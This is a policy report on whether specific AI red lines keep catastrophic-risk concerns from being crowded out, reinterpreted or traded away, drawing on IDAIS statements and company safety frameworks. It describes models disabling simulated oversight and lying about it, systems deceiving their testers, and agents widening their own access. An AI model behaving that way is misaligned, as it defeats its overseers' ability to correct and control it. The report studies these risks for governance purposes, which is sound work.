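# Fixed red lines as a safeguard against the dilution of catastrophic AI concerns

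## How catastrophic AI risk can lose its place on a broad agenda

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence causes or enables mass death, or an irreversible loss of human control, on a national or global scale. The term covers both the worry that people will use AI to do something terrible and the separate worry that an AI system will become impossible to stop.

Biological weapons are the standard example of misuse. An attacker with little training used to need an expert's help whenever a lab procedure went wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that governments initiated at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the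 models would help a novice build a weapon. Experts still disagree about how much such help matters in practice, since an attacker must also obtain equipment and regulated materials and do difficult work by hand.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for it: the system must be able to undermine oversight, it must tend to do so, and someone must deploy it where it has the opportunity. Researchers have produced small versions of this in the laboratory. When they told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false answers about what they had done. In the catastrophic case, a far more capable system behaves this way and has access to cloud computers on which it could copy itself. Some experts think human extinction could follow, while others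 find the whole scenario implausible.

### Why people who fear catastrophe look for allies

The public seems less willing to act on extinction risk than on AI's harms to jobs or the environment. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a March 2026 trial in which the Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about various AI harms and measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job loss scored 58 and human extinction 14. The essay also compares PauseAI's biggest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against a single data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Signing is easier than marching, so the comparison favours the petition. *From Catastrophic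 to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) argues that campaigners who want policy on catastrophic risk should talk to the public about jobs, relationships and mental health.

Groups worried about catastrophic AI risk look for partners who already have members, and child safety groups are the most obvious choice. In February 2026 a Nebraska committee considered LB 1083, a bill to make large AI developers and chatbot providers write safety plans covering both catastrophic risks and risks to children. The Nebraska Legislature's witness list includes an analyst from the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, alongside Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Nebraska Family Alliance and the Nebraska Catholic Conference. The Secure AI Project gained fellow witnesses whom a conservative legislature trusts. The family groups gained a bill that would place new duties on chatbot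 companies, and a specialist to argue for the details.

AI safety campaigners and organised labour find common ground on corporate power. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, another Forum essay, describes a Pittsburgh coalition that wants a treaty between the United States and China and includes two unions of roughly 1,000 members each. Nationally, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA have signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside churches, parents' groups and the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned on large-scale technological risks since 2014. The unions gained a principle that AI's prosperity "should be shared broadly" and a well-funded partner in the Future of Life Institute, which planned to spend up to $8 million on a related advertising campaign.

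Human rights and development enter the agenda mostly through diplomacy. Human rights advocates and people who fear losing control of AI systems both want human oversight of them. Development is harder to reconcile with limits on AI. Bengio and colleagues estimate that AI adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and governments in that position have more reason to ask for access than for restraint. If a global limit on AI needs their signatures, it will have to offer them access.

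All these partners have their own agendas and could manage without the groups focused on catastrophic risk. The AI Now Institute announced a "People's AI Action Plan" from more than 90 labour, consumer, environmental-justice and other organisations, written to counter the Trump administration's AI programme. By late March 2026, according to *AI populism's warning shots*, every established interest group in Washington was rushing to write an AI plan.

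### Crowding, reinterpretation and trade

Dilution here means a fall in the attention, resources or commitments given to catastrophic AI risk as other concerns join the same agenda. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht expects a popular AI safety movement to fill up with people whose real grievance is with technology companies, inequality or the environment, until it becomes "an everything bagel of populist commitments" and the original concern no longer drives it. Something similar can happen to a treaty, a summit or a bill in at least three ways.

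The simplest way for catastrophic risk to lose its place is crowding. When more items share the same hours, pages and money, each gets less. In July 2026 all 193 UN member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists the meeting's four themes: AI's opportunities and implications, the gap between countries that have AI and those that lack it, safe and trustworthy AI, and human oversight. Catastrophic risk was only a part of one theme, perhaps of two, and nobody had to speak against it for that to happen. In the consultations beforehand, most groups ranked safety first, and only governments put capacity-building at the top.

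The Pro-Human declaration shows how other concerns can crowd catastrophic risk within a single text. About six of its 33 principles concern control over powerful systems. One would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for it. Another rules out systems that can replicate themselves or resist shutdown. These strong provisions survived the drafting, but *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's announcement of the declaration, highlighted other specific principles for journalists: the ban on legal personhood for AI, the labelling of bots and criminal liability for executives. The announcement did give the most prominence in its polling to the general principle that humanity must stay in control, which 83% of respondents supported.

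Reinterpretation keeps a word on the agenda but changes its meaning. "Safety" is the word most exposed to this. In California, OpenAI sponsored the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, calls an "AI safety ballot initiative". EPIC and its partners wanted it withdrawn because they thought its protections for children were too narrow and its limits on lawsuits too generous to the company, so both sides were arguing about children. At the G7 summit in June 2026, leaders committed to "safety-by-design" in a declaration about minors online. In a foreword to the international safety report itself, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, ties AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and "institutional readiness".

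None of this is dishonest, since chatbots that harm children are unsafe in any ordinary sense of the word. But a government can then truthfully report real progress on AI safety while having done nothing about pandemics or loss of control. Agendas can also narrow. Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had covered.

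The best-documented form is trade, in which somebody gives the item up in a bargain, usually to save the rest. In early 2026 Tennessee legislators introduced a bill much like Nebraska's. As LegiList's *HB 1898* summarises it, the bill combined "catastrophic risk" and "child safety risk" under the heading "covered risk". Then the White House contacted them. Its own policy already treated the two risks differently. According to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*, the president's executive order against state AI laws exempts child-safety measures. On 7 April the Senate sponsor, Ken Yager, told a committee that a phone call that morning had led to an amendment deleting parts of the bill. In remarks quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said the bill would no longer regulate a company just for being a frontier developer and would apply to "only chatbots".

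How much was removed is less certain than that suggests. StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) describes a version that still required plans for catastrophic risks, though it defined those risks more narrowly. The House passed its amended bill 94 to 0 on 16 April, but LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026) shows that the Senate companion bill went back to committee the day before and records no enactment.

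Nebraska is a clearer example. The joint bill on children's safety and catastrophic risk was narrowed to chatbots there too, and the legislature postponed it indefinitely on 17 April, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026). JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reports that a separate chatbot bill had become law three days earlier. Children's safety therefore still had a bill after the joint one was narrowed, but catastrophic risk did not.

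An issue paired with catastrophic AI risk can suffer too. A Utah bill, HB 286, also combined AI transparency with children's safety, and the White House called it "unfixable". Utah Public Radio (2026) reports that the House set the bill aside and never took a final vote, so its protections for children failed along with the rest.

### The case for a broad agenda

Not every new item on the agenda threatens the place of catastrophic risk, and some have a claim to attention that outweighs strategic considerations. According to EPIC, at least seven families have sued OpenAI over teenage suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT. Such harms have already happened to identifiable people, who are owed an answer whether or not it helps anyone pass a law about bioweapons.

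The old agenda may also have been too narrow because a small group of similar people wrote it, and they could well have misjudged what matters. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* points to people AI is hurting now, such as graduates who can't find work, women humiliated by deepfakes and content moderators in Nairobi, and observes that hardly any of them belong to the AI safety community.

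Catastrophic AI risk has little public prominence to lose by sharing an agenda with other issues. Transformer cites polling by the Seismic Foundation in which existential risk came last among the public's AI concerns in every demographic group. Nor did a narrow scope protect California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that covered only very large or costly models. AI companies strongly opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Catastrophic risk may gain more from a quarter of the agenda at a meeting that every government attends than from the full agenda at a meeting that few attend.

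Supporters of broad coalitions also argue that concerns about catastrophic and immediate harms reinforce each other. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 American and British participants, in which reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms. This result is reassuring, but it doesn't address the fear behind dilution, which is that attention to immediate harms will crowd out catastrophic risk. The experiments also measured how much people worry, which isn't limited in the way committee time is.

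The essay argues better from history. The death of Molly Russell, a British teenager, began as a story about children and Instagram and helped produce the Online Safety Act, which ministers have kept extending. Perhaps a chatbot law could be extended in the same way to cover frontier models. There was no sign of this in spring 2026, when the bills in Tennessee and Nebraska got narrower and lost their frontier rules. But two states under pressure from the same administration are thin evidence for a general rule.

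### The proposed safeguard

If coalitions are hard to avoid and joining them carries a real risk of dilution, a natural response is to state the original concern in fixed terms that are hard to weaken. Leicht offers part of the reasoning for this remedy without endorsing it. Leicht argues that movements hold together around specific demands and that AI safety lacks stable ones. It also lacks a visible measure of success like the count of road deaths, which let traffic-safety campaigners move from seatbelts to speed limits without losing sight of their goal.

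Most official statements on catastrophic AI risk use general risk language, naming a danger such as "catastrophic harm" without saying what is forbidden. The alternative is a short list of red lines prohibiting specific AI uses, behaviours or capabilities, whatever their benefits. This report examines the claim that such prohibitions are harder to crowd out, reinterpret or trade away than general warnings. Leicht's examples give reason to be cautious about this claim. A movement that had organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would now be defending a demand that nobody could carry out.

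Three sets of texts put the idea of fixed red lines into practice. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists the red lines from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which are meetings of scientists, as covering unauthorised self-replication, deception, power-seeking, cyberattacks and help with producing weapons. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 public appeal, asks governments to agree on prohibitions of this kind. AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set intolerable-risk thresholds in their safety frameworks. These are levels of risk or capability at which a developer says it will not proceed unless adequate safeguards are in place.

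## What a red line specifies: the scientists' prohibitions and the developers' thresholds

A complete red line for AI needs four parts: the thing it forbids, a test for a crossing, a consequence, and somebody with the authority to decide. A speed limit works because the law settles all four in advance. It forbids driving faster than, say, 50 kilometres an hour on a particular road, the police check speeds with a camera, a driver who breaks the limit pays a fine, and a court rules on disputed cases. A warning about "catastrophic harm" includes none of these parts. The red lines that scientists and companies have published include some of them, and they differ in which ones they leave out.

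A red line can restrict how people use AI, or it can restrict the capabilities or behaviour of the AI system itself. A use line might prohibit governments from giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Inspectors would look for a breach in command procedures and contracts, and the AI itself could be quite ordinary. A capability line limits what a system could do if someone let it, so evaluators can check for a crossing before release. A behaviour line covers what the system actually does, which requires monitoring after release. The Global Call for AI Red Lines gives examples of both use lines and lines on systems, while the scientists' and developers' texts deal almost entirely with systems.

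Red lines also differ in whether they allow exceptions for good safeguards. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the idea of AI red lines partly to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines, which treat some risks as intolerable in themselves rather than as something to manage. The ban on military stockpiles of nerve gas is absolute, so a state can't keep one by promising to guard it well. Under a conditional threshold, a developer may build the dangerous capability if the protection around it is good enough.

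### The five Beijing lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, when the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang brought Chinese and Western colleagues together. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) published their joint statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories recommended "clear red lines" but named none. They did specify that if a system crossed one, it and every copy of it should be terminated immediately, and that developers should have to convince regulators in advance that this would never be necessary.

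In Beijing in March 2024, IDAIS set out five prohibitions in its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. Its signatories called the list non-exhaustive. The table rates each prohibition on what it forbids and on how anyone would test whether it had been crossed.

| Line | Kind | The thing it forbids | The test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Capability | Clear for copying, less so for improving: being able to do either without human approval and assistance | Partial. Evaluators can stage self-copying in a sealed environment, but the text does not define approval |
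| Power seeking | Behaviour | Vague: actions that "unduly" increase the system's power and influence | None |
| Assisting weapon development | Capability, judged by its effect on people | Clear subject, no amount: "substantially" increasing people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction | Partial. Trials can compare people with and without the system, but the text sets no pass mark |
| Cyberattacks | Capability | Fairly clear: being able to carry out seriously costly attacks autonomously | Partial. Evaluators can use simulated networks, but "serious financial losses" has no figure |
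| Deception | Capability | Clear: consistently misleading designers or regulators about the other four | Weak. A system that crosses this line is by definition good at fooling the people who test it |

The other two parts are the same for all five lines. National regulators would decide, under rules aligned across countries, and would register the largest models and training runs. An international audit would check each country's rules, and a country whose rules fell short would lose access to global markets. The signatories did not repeat the Oxford demand to shut down every copy, and they did not say what should happen to a system found to be able to copy itself. They also knew that the tests were missing, since they asked for methods to put the lines into practice before there was a meaningful risk of anyone crossing them.

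None of the five red lines is complete, and the one on power seeking barely sets a limit. The line on weapons assistance is the most complete because it relies on existing law, the biological and chemical weapons conventions. The cyberattack line covers only attacks that an AI system executes autonomously, so it may not cover a criminal who directs the system at every step.

Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements, according to IDAIS, but in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues call the Beijing lines "somewhat ad hoc". They divide an AI catastrophe into a triggering event, a failure of the AI system and an escalation to mass harm, and look for a prohibition that would interrupt each stage. They arrive at four lines, one of which, that AI must not bypass effective human oversight, covers both deception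 and power seeking.

Zeng and colleagues derive their four red lines more neatly than the Beijing statement does, but the lines are no easier to test. One forbids AI to do independent research on technologies without clear benefits for human well-being, which is far less precise than a ban on helping with weapons. The researchers acknowledge this and list the definitions each line still needs. Their theory also broadened the list by leading them to a new prohibition on helping anyone take mass action against people without their consent. This includes mass surveillance, which is a grave wrong but need not kill anyone or end human control.

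### What Venice, Shanghai and London changed

The Beijing signatories promised to build on their list at later meetings, but they have mostly worked on its missing parts instead. In September 2024 they met in Venice and issued IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). Its recommendations include requiring frontier developers to demonstrate to domestic authorities that their systems will not cross lines such as Beijing's. Gardels prints the recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

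The Oxford and Beijing statements had already placed this burden of proof on developers, and in 2023 Russell had put the point bluntly: "if they cannot do that, they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." The Venice statement added a procedure. Regulators would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be coming close to a red line. A model below them would need only limited testing. For an advanced system above them, the developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the design has a low probability of causing harm. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or deployment. Monitoring would continue after release, with automatic checks that could shut a model down if somebody ran it outside the conditions assumed in its safety case.

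Tests are much better at finding a dangerous ability than at showing that none exists, so it matters who has to provide the evidence. An ordinary prohibition requires a regulator to find a violation, while the Venice procedure withholds permission until the developer makes a case for safety. But the procedure also makes the red lines less strict. Beijing's wording is absolute ("no AI system should..."), whereas a safety case has to establish only a low probability of harm, and the scientists gave no figure for "low".

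The Shanghai dialogue of July 2025 was about deception. By the organisers' account, the scientists called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The *Special Edition* (2025) from Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise whose chief executive signed the statement, describes these as lines on behaviour. It also notes that earlier statements had put the risks largely in the future, while the Shanghai signatories wrote that some systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts".

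That comes close to describing a crossing of Beijing's deception line. The scientists did not declare one, and the wording allowed them not to, since the line covers only systems that mislead people "consistently" and about the four other prohibitions. Still, when faced with evidence of behavior close to a line they had written, they asked for lines that somebody could verify.

The fifth dialogue took place in London in April 2026. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises the result. A Chinese news page, Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), contains the full English text, which does not include the phrase "red line". The signatories asked governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and a delay, though "not necessarily permanent". They wanted a legal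 compact because they thought voluntary commitments were not enough. For biology, they proposed tiers of oversight like laboratory safety levels, so that developers would not make the important judgements alone.

The London statement is firmer than any earlier one about who decides, but it forbids very little outright. Its signatories reported that some frontier systems can now carry out offensive cyber operations that used to take specialists weeks. This ability is hard to distinguish from the one that the Beijing statement had ruled out two years earlier. The signatories recommended giving vetted defenders early access so that they could fix weaknesses before wider release, and did not call for withdrawing the systems. Their advice may well be more useful than withdrawal in the circumstances.

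Three of the five Beijing lines concern loss of control, but the London text mentions it only near the end, as one of the "broader set of risks ahead". The dialogues take up different themes, so this may reflect the programme of one meeting. If it reflects a wider shift, attention to one half of catastrophic AI risk has started to displace attention to the other, even without competition from child safety or labour rights.

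### Does approved AI research cross the self-improvement line?

AI does a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warns that these companies believe they could be close to fully automating AI research. Much of that research goes into the next generation of models. The Beijing line explicitly counts creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability as self-improvement, so it applies even when a laboratory's model improves a different model.

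Read literally, the red line probably does not prohibit approved research yet. It forbids any AI system that can improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance", and people at the laboratories still choose the projects, pay for the computing and do part of the work. Both approval and assistance are required, so a laboratory whose staff authorised everything but contributed nothing would cross the line. "Assistance" is the weak point, because the human contribution shrinks towards a signature as automation proceeds, and the scientists did not say when a signature stops counting as help. They also did not say how closely the person signing must examine the work. A researcher who reads the plan for each training run has given explicit approval, but arguably so has a manager who authorises six months of work by a thousand AI agents without looking at any of the experiments.

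The words "able to" make the prohibition even harder to apply, because they refer to what a system could do, whatever it does under supervision. A system that could run the whole research cycle if left alone with enough chips would cross the line even if people approved each step. The laboratory might reply that the system isn't able to do this because it can't get the chips without permission. On that reading, the prohibition is a rule about access controls, and whether the same model is allowed could depend on where it runs.

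The bigger problem is that the danger could arise even if people approved every step leading to it. The employees fear that capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, while competition stops any single company from slowing down. The specification problem is that the more exactly somebody defines a limit so that others can test it, the less closely the limit may match the danger it is meant to prevent. For example, an auditor can check whether a person approved a training run, but it is much harder to check whether that person understood it.

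In September 2026, three civil society organisations, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, asked governments in their *Statement on RSI 2026* to limit recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI in a repeating cycle. Such a limit could also apply to approved research. To be testable, it would need some measure of speed, or of the share of the work that people still do, rather than a record of who approved the work.

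### When is a gain in power "undue"?

The Beijing scientists forbade only actions that "unduly" increase an AI system's power and influence, and they did not define "unduly". A ban on every increase would have ended the use of AI agents, which routinely gain power in small ways. For example, a coding agent asks for access to a database, or a purchasing agent opens an account with a supplier.

Zeng and colleagues would tie it to human consent, which keeps final authority with people. An agent would cross the line if it found a password in a file and used it, but not if it asked for the password and was given it. Auditors could apply this rule by comparing the permissions an agent holds with those that people granted it. The rule works less well when the system has influenced the consent, for example by persuading overworked staff to widen its access, or by becoming so useful that no ministry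 would dare to switch it off. The Oxford signatories had already warned that even aligned AI systems "could destabilize or disempower existing institutions".

A regulator could ask instead whether the task required the gain. An agent that tidies spreadsheets doesn't need administrator rights, even if someone approved them. But an instruction such as "raise our market share" could be used to justify almost any gain. The most testable rule would list, before deployment, the accounts, money, computing power and permissions an agent may hold, and treat anything beyond the list as a crossing. Small breaches would be common, and no government would terminate a system and all its copies because an agent had opened a second email account. The regulator would soon add a minimum size for breaches and a chance to correct them, which would make the absolute line conditional.

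### "Unless adequately mitigated"

Developers began with conditional thresholds. In May 2024, sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework, which is a policy on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable".

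Those three words move the prohibition from the model to whatever danger remains after protection. Write C for what a model can do, S for the safeguards around it, and R(C, S) for the risk that is left. Beijing's cyberattack line forbids C above a certain level, whatever S may be. The Seoul formula forbids a company to go ahead only when

R(C, S) > T,

where T is the threshold that the company itself has set. A company with a more dangerous model can limit C or strengthen S, and strengthening S lets it sell the model.

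The two approaches are closer on weapons than on cyberattacks and self-copying. The Beijing statement forbids AI to increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, and a model that reliably refuses to help does not increase that ability. For cyberattacks and self-copying, the statement forbids AI to be "able to" do them, so safeguards that only prevent a model from using an ability do little to satisfy the prohibition.

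The Seoul text does contain a prohibition. "In the extreme", a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold. But the company makes the assessment, and it consults its home government on the thresholds only "as appropriate". Signatories may also change their approach if they publish their reasons. The text specifies no test beyond the statement that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Of the four parts of a complete line, the Seoul text states the consequence clearly but leaves each company to define what is forbidden, choose the test and judge its own compliance.

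The conditional halt predates the Seoul summit. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) quotes 2023 guidance from the US standards agency NIST, under which development should stop when catastrophic risks are present, "until risks can be sufficiently managed". By September 2024 people were also calling this sort of halt a red line. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) uses the term for the point at which a developer must pause and work out how to make the system safe before continuing. A Beijing red line is a prohibition that applies to everyone, so the shared name makes it easy to mistake a promise to pause for a promise never to cross the line.

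### Capability level, safeguard, halt

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve company frameworks. Companies revise these documents, so the wordings here are the ones METR collected in December 2025.

To write a typical framework, a developer starts with a way a catastrophe could happen and identifies which capability a model would have to contribute. For biological weapons, OpenAI set its "High" level at a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. Anthropic's nearest equivalent was a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons. The developer then tests its models for signs of that capability, for example by asking them expert questions or running trials that measure how much they help novices.

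A model that reaches the level triggers two kinds of safeguard. The developer restricts what users can get from the model, and it protects the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because a thief who copies them can remove the restrictions. Under OpenAI's framework, the company cannot release a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Meta's framework more explicitly committed the company to stopping development if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk.

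All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for deployment, but fewer commit to more drastic steps. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer usually adds safeguards, as several did with new models in 2025 in case the models could help novices build weapons. An absolute ban on that capability would have required them to withhold the models until they could rule out the danger. Under the Seoul formula, a developer can release such a model and still keep its promise if the protections are adequate.

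The frameworks also address a different set of risks from the Beijing list. Their most common subjects are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and only some companies test for self-replication or deception. The companies' version is better targeted on AI research. It covers what METR describes as a model speeding up AI development by automating research at the level of human experts, whether or not a manager has approved the work.

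The twelve frameworks also provide a little evidence on dilution. Three of them, Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's, have no capability thresholds. Cohere's and NVIDIA's are also the two that list unlawful discrimination as a risk, while the nine with thresholds cover only weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Perhaps a company chooses a narrower set of risks when it must say at what point it would stop. But the reason may equally be that Cohere and NVIDIA have different businesses from the rest, and three companies are too few to tell.

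### Yellow and red lines in Shanghai

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published China's best-known framework in July 2025 as a model for other developers. It covers seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. It therefore brings most of the scientists' Beijing list into a developer's document, including the loss-of-control items that many Western companies leave out.

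Each area has a yellow line as well as a red one. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had proposed both lines at a Shanghai conference in 2024. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) explains the yellow line much as the Venice signatories explained their early-warning thresholds. Models need only basic testing until they cross it, and stricter assurance after that. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protection and oversight before proceeding, and crossing a red line "can trigger" restrictions on further development or release. This is weaker than the promise made in Seoul not to develop or deploy at all.

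The red line for biology includes "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", and the framework prescribes standard question sets as the test. Read literally, this wording would cover a good microbiology textbook, which lowers those barriers a little, so where the line falls depends on what score counts as crossing it.

The laboratory also applied the framework to 18 leading models and reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) that none crossed a red line. None crossed even a yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, though most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. But nine months later, the London signatories warned that groups with minimal capacity would have some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. A yellow line is useful only if it gives people enough time to act before a model reaches the red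 one, and for cyberattacks that time may now be only months.

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI, which had signed in Seoul as Zhipu.ai, followed with a framework for models whose weights anyone can download (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). The Seoul condition "unless adequately mitigated" is hardest to meet for such models. The London signatories called the models' built-in safeguards fragile and often bypassed, and said that releasing the models is irreversible. If S can fall to nearly zero after release, the Seoul formula comes close to an absolute limit on C.

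### Putting a number on "meaningful uplift"

CBRN uplift is help from AI that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons materially easier to obtain or use. Nearly every framework has a threshold for it, usually described with an adjective rather than a quantity. In a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues reviewed the existing thresholds and found them "largely qualitative and/or capability-based". They think "meaningful uplift" identifies the right danger but is too imprecise to enforce consistently. The London scientists used the same phrase in 2026, also without giving a figure.

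Some companies defend this vagueness. Microsoft argues in its framework that qualitative thresholds leave flexibility while the science of assessing these risks is young. xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores, and risk tiers should be "measurable" under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Jackson and colleagues describe three quantities that could be used to build a measurable version: how often people attempt an attack, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much harm follows. Suppose the harm is a biological attack that kills more than 50 people, a figure taken from SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and that ten small groups attempt one each year. The probabilities below are invented to show the method.

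| Step | With the internet only | With an unprotected model |
|---|---|---|
| Plan a workable method | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Obtain the materials | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Do the laboratory work | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Carry out the release | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| All four steps | 0.0002 | 0.0018 |

Ten attempts a year give 0.002 expected attacks without the model and 0.018 with it. The uplift is the difference, 0.016 a year, or about one extra attack every 60 years. A regulator could define "meaningful" uplift as more than, say, 0.001 extra attacks a year, or one every thousand years. The unprotected model's uplift is 16 times that limit.

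The same calculation gives a threshold for "adequately mitigated". If safeguards prevent a share s of the attackers from getting any help, the remaining uplift is 0.016 × (1 − s). To bring it down to 0.001, s must be at least 0.9375, so the safeguards have to deny help to about 94% of attackers. A company could release the model if it could show 97%, but would have to wait if it could show only 80%.

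A threshold depends as much on its baseline as on its limit. OpenAI measured a model's help against the tools available in 2021, so its baseline stays fixed. Meta asked whether AI would "uniquely enable" an attack. On one reading, a model that only matched its rivals would add nothing unique, so the threshold would rise whenever a competitor released something dangerous.

The number of attempts is the weakest figure in the example. If one group a year tries instead of ten, safeguards need to stop only 38% of attackers, but if a hundred groups try, safeguards need to stop 99.4%. Nobody can run an experiment to find out which number is right. Jackson and colleagues describe methods for collecting expert estimates and carrying the uncertainty through to the result, which is then a range. Somebody must then decide whether to use the middle of the range or its pessimistic end. The baseline will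 also get harder to establish as fewer attackers work without AI.

A regulator could avoid all this by using only what a trial can measure. For example, a model might cross the line if volunteers using it completed a harmless stand-in for the laboratory work twice as often as volunteers with only the internet. Two evaluators could apply that rule and get the same answer. But a model that tripled attackers' success at planning and did not help with their laboratory work would not cross the line, even though it would triple the number of attacks in the example above.

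## The argument that specific prohibitions resist dilution

Campaigners usually defend red lines as a way to prevent disasters. The claim that red lines also resist dilution is a separate one, and it rests on five premises:

1. Parties can converge on a named prohibition without agreeing on the reasons for it.
2. People notice when someone removes or weakens it, whereas a general phrase can quietly change its meaning.
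3. Other items can join the list without displacing it.
4. It still holds when the technology reaches it.
5. Its costs are acceptable.

The last two are included because a prohibition could stay on the agenda and still be useless. Developers might ignore it as soon as it began to constrain them, or it might do more harm than good.

### Agreeing on a point without agreeing on why

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1980) asks how enemies limit a war when they can hardly talk to each other. One of his examples is poison gas. Two armies could settle on many restrictions, such as gas only against soldiers, gas only for the defending side, or gas only after a warning. Some of these might make more sense than a total ban. But each army has to guess which restriction the other has in mind, and a wrong first guess may spoil the chance of any limit. "No gas" is the one rule that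 each can expect the other to think of. Game theorists call such an option a focal point, meaning one that people choose because it stands out and they therefore expect others to choose it.

Schelling thinks people recognise differences of kind much more easily than differences of degree. In Korea the armies observed a distinction between atomic weapons and all others, but he doubts they could have kept to a tacit limit on the size of atomic weapons. A ban on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons is simple in the same way as a rule of "no gas", because it allows no exceptions. The Beijing line on weapons assistance is closer to a rule of "some gas", because it forbids only help that "substantially" increases people's abilities.

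The legal scholar Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, explains that the parties to a legal controversy often agree on an outcome and a narrow explanation for it without resolving their disagreement about principle. When an abstraction divides them, they move to something more particular. A general who fears an accidental war and a bishop who believes that only a person may decide to take a life could both sign the ban on AI launch authority. If the text opened with a theory of existential risk, they would have to argue about that first.

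The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* makes a similar claim about governments. Its FAQ argues that red lines are feasible because they are "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", as even rival governments want to avoid disasters that would cross their borders.

So far, though, the campaign has shown agreement on the idea of red lines but not on any particular line. The main text names none, and the organisers say they do not endorse any specific example in the FAQ. Segerie, one of the lead organisers, told an online critic that the call was "intentionally broad on the specifics" and that the exact wording had to come from a dedicated negotiation. This may be a sensible way to start a campaign, but it reverses the order Sunstein describes, because more than 300 prominent people have agreed on the abstraction and postponed the particulars. Nobody knows how many of them would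 sign the same list of red lines.

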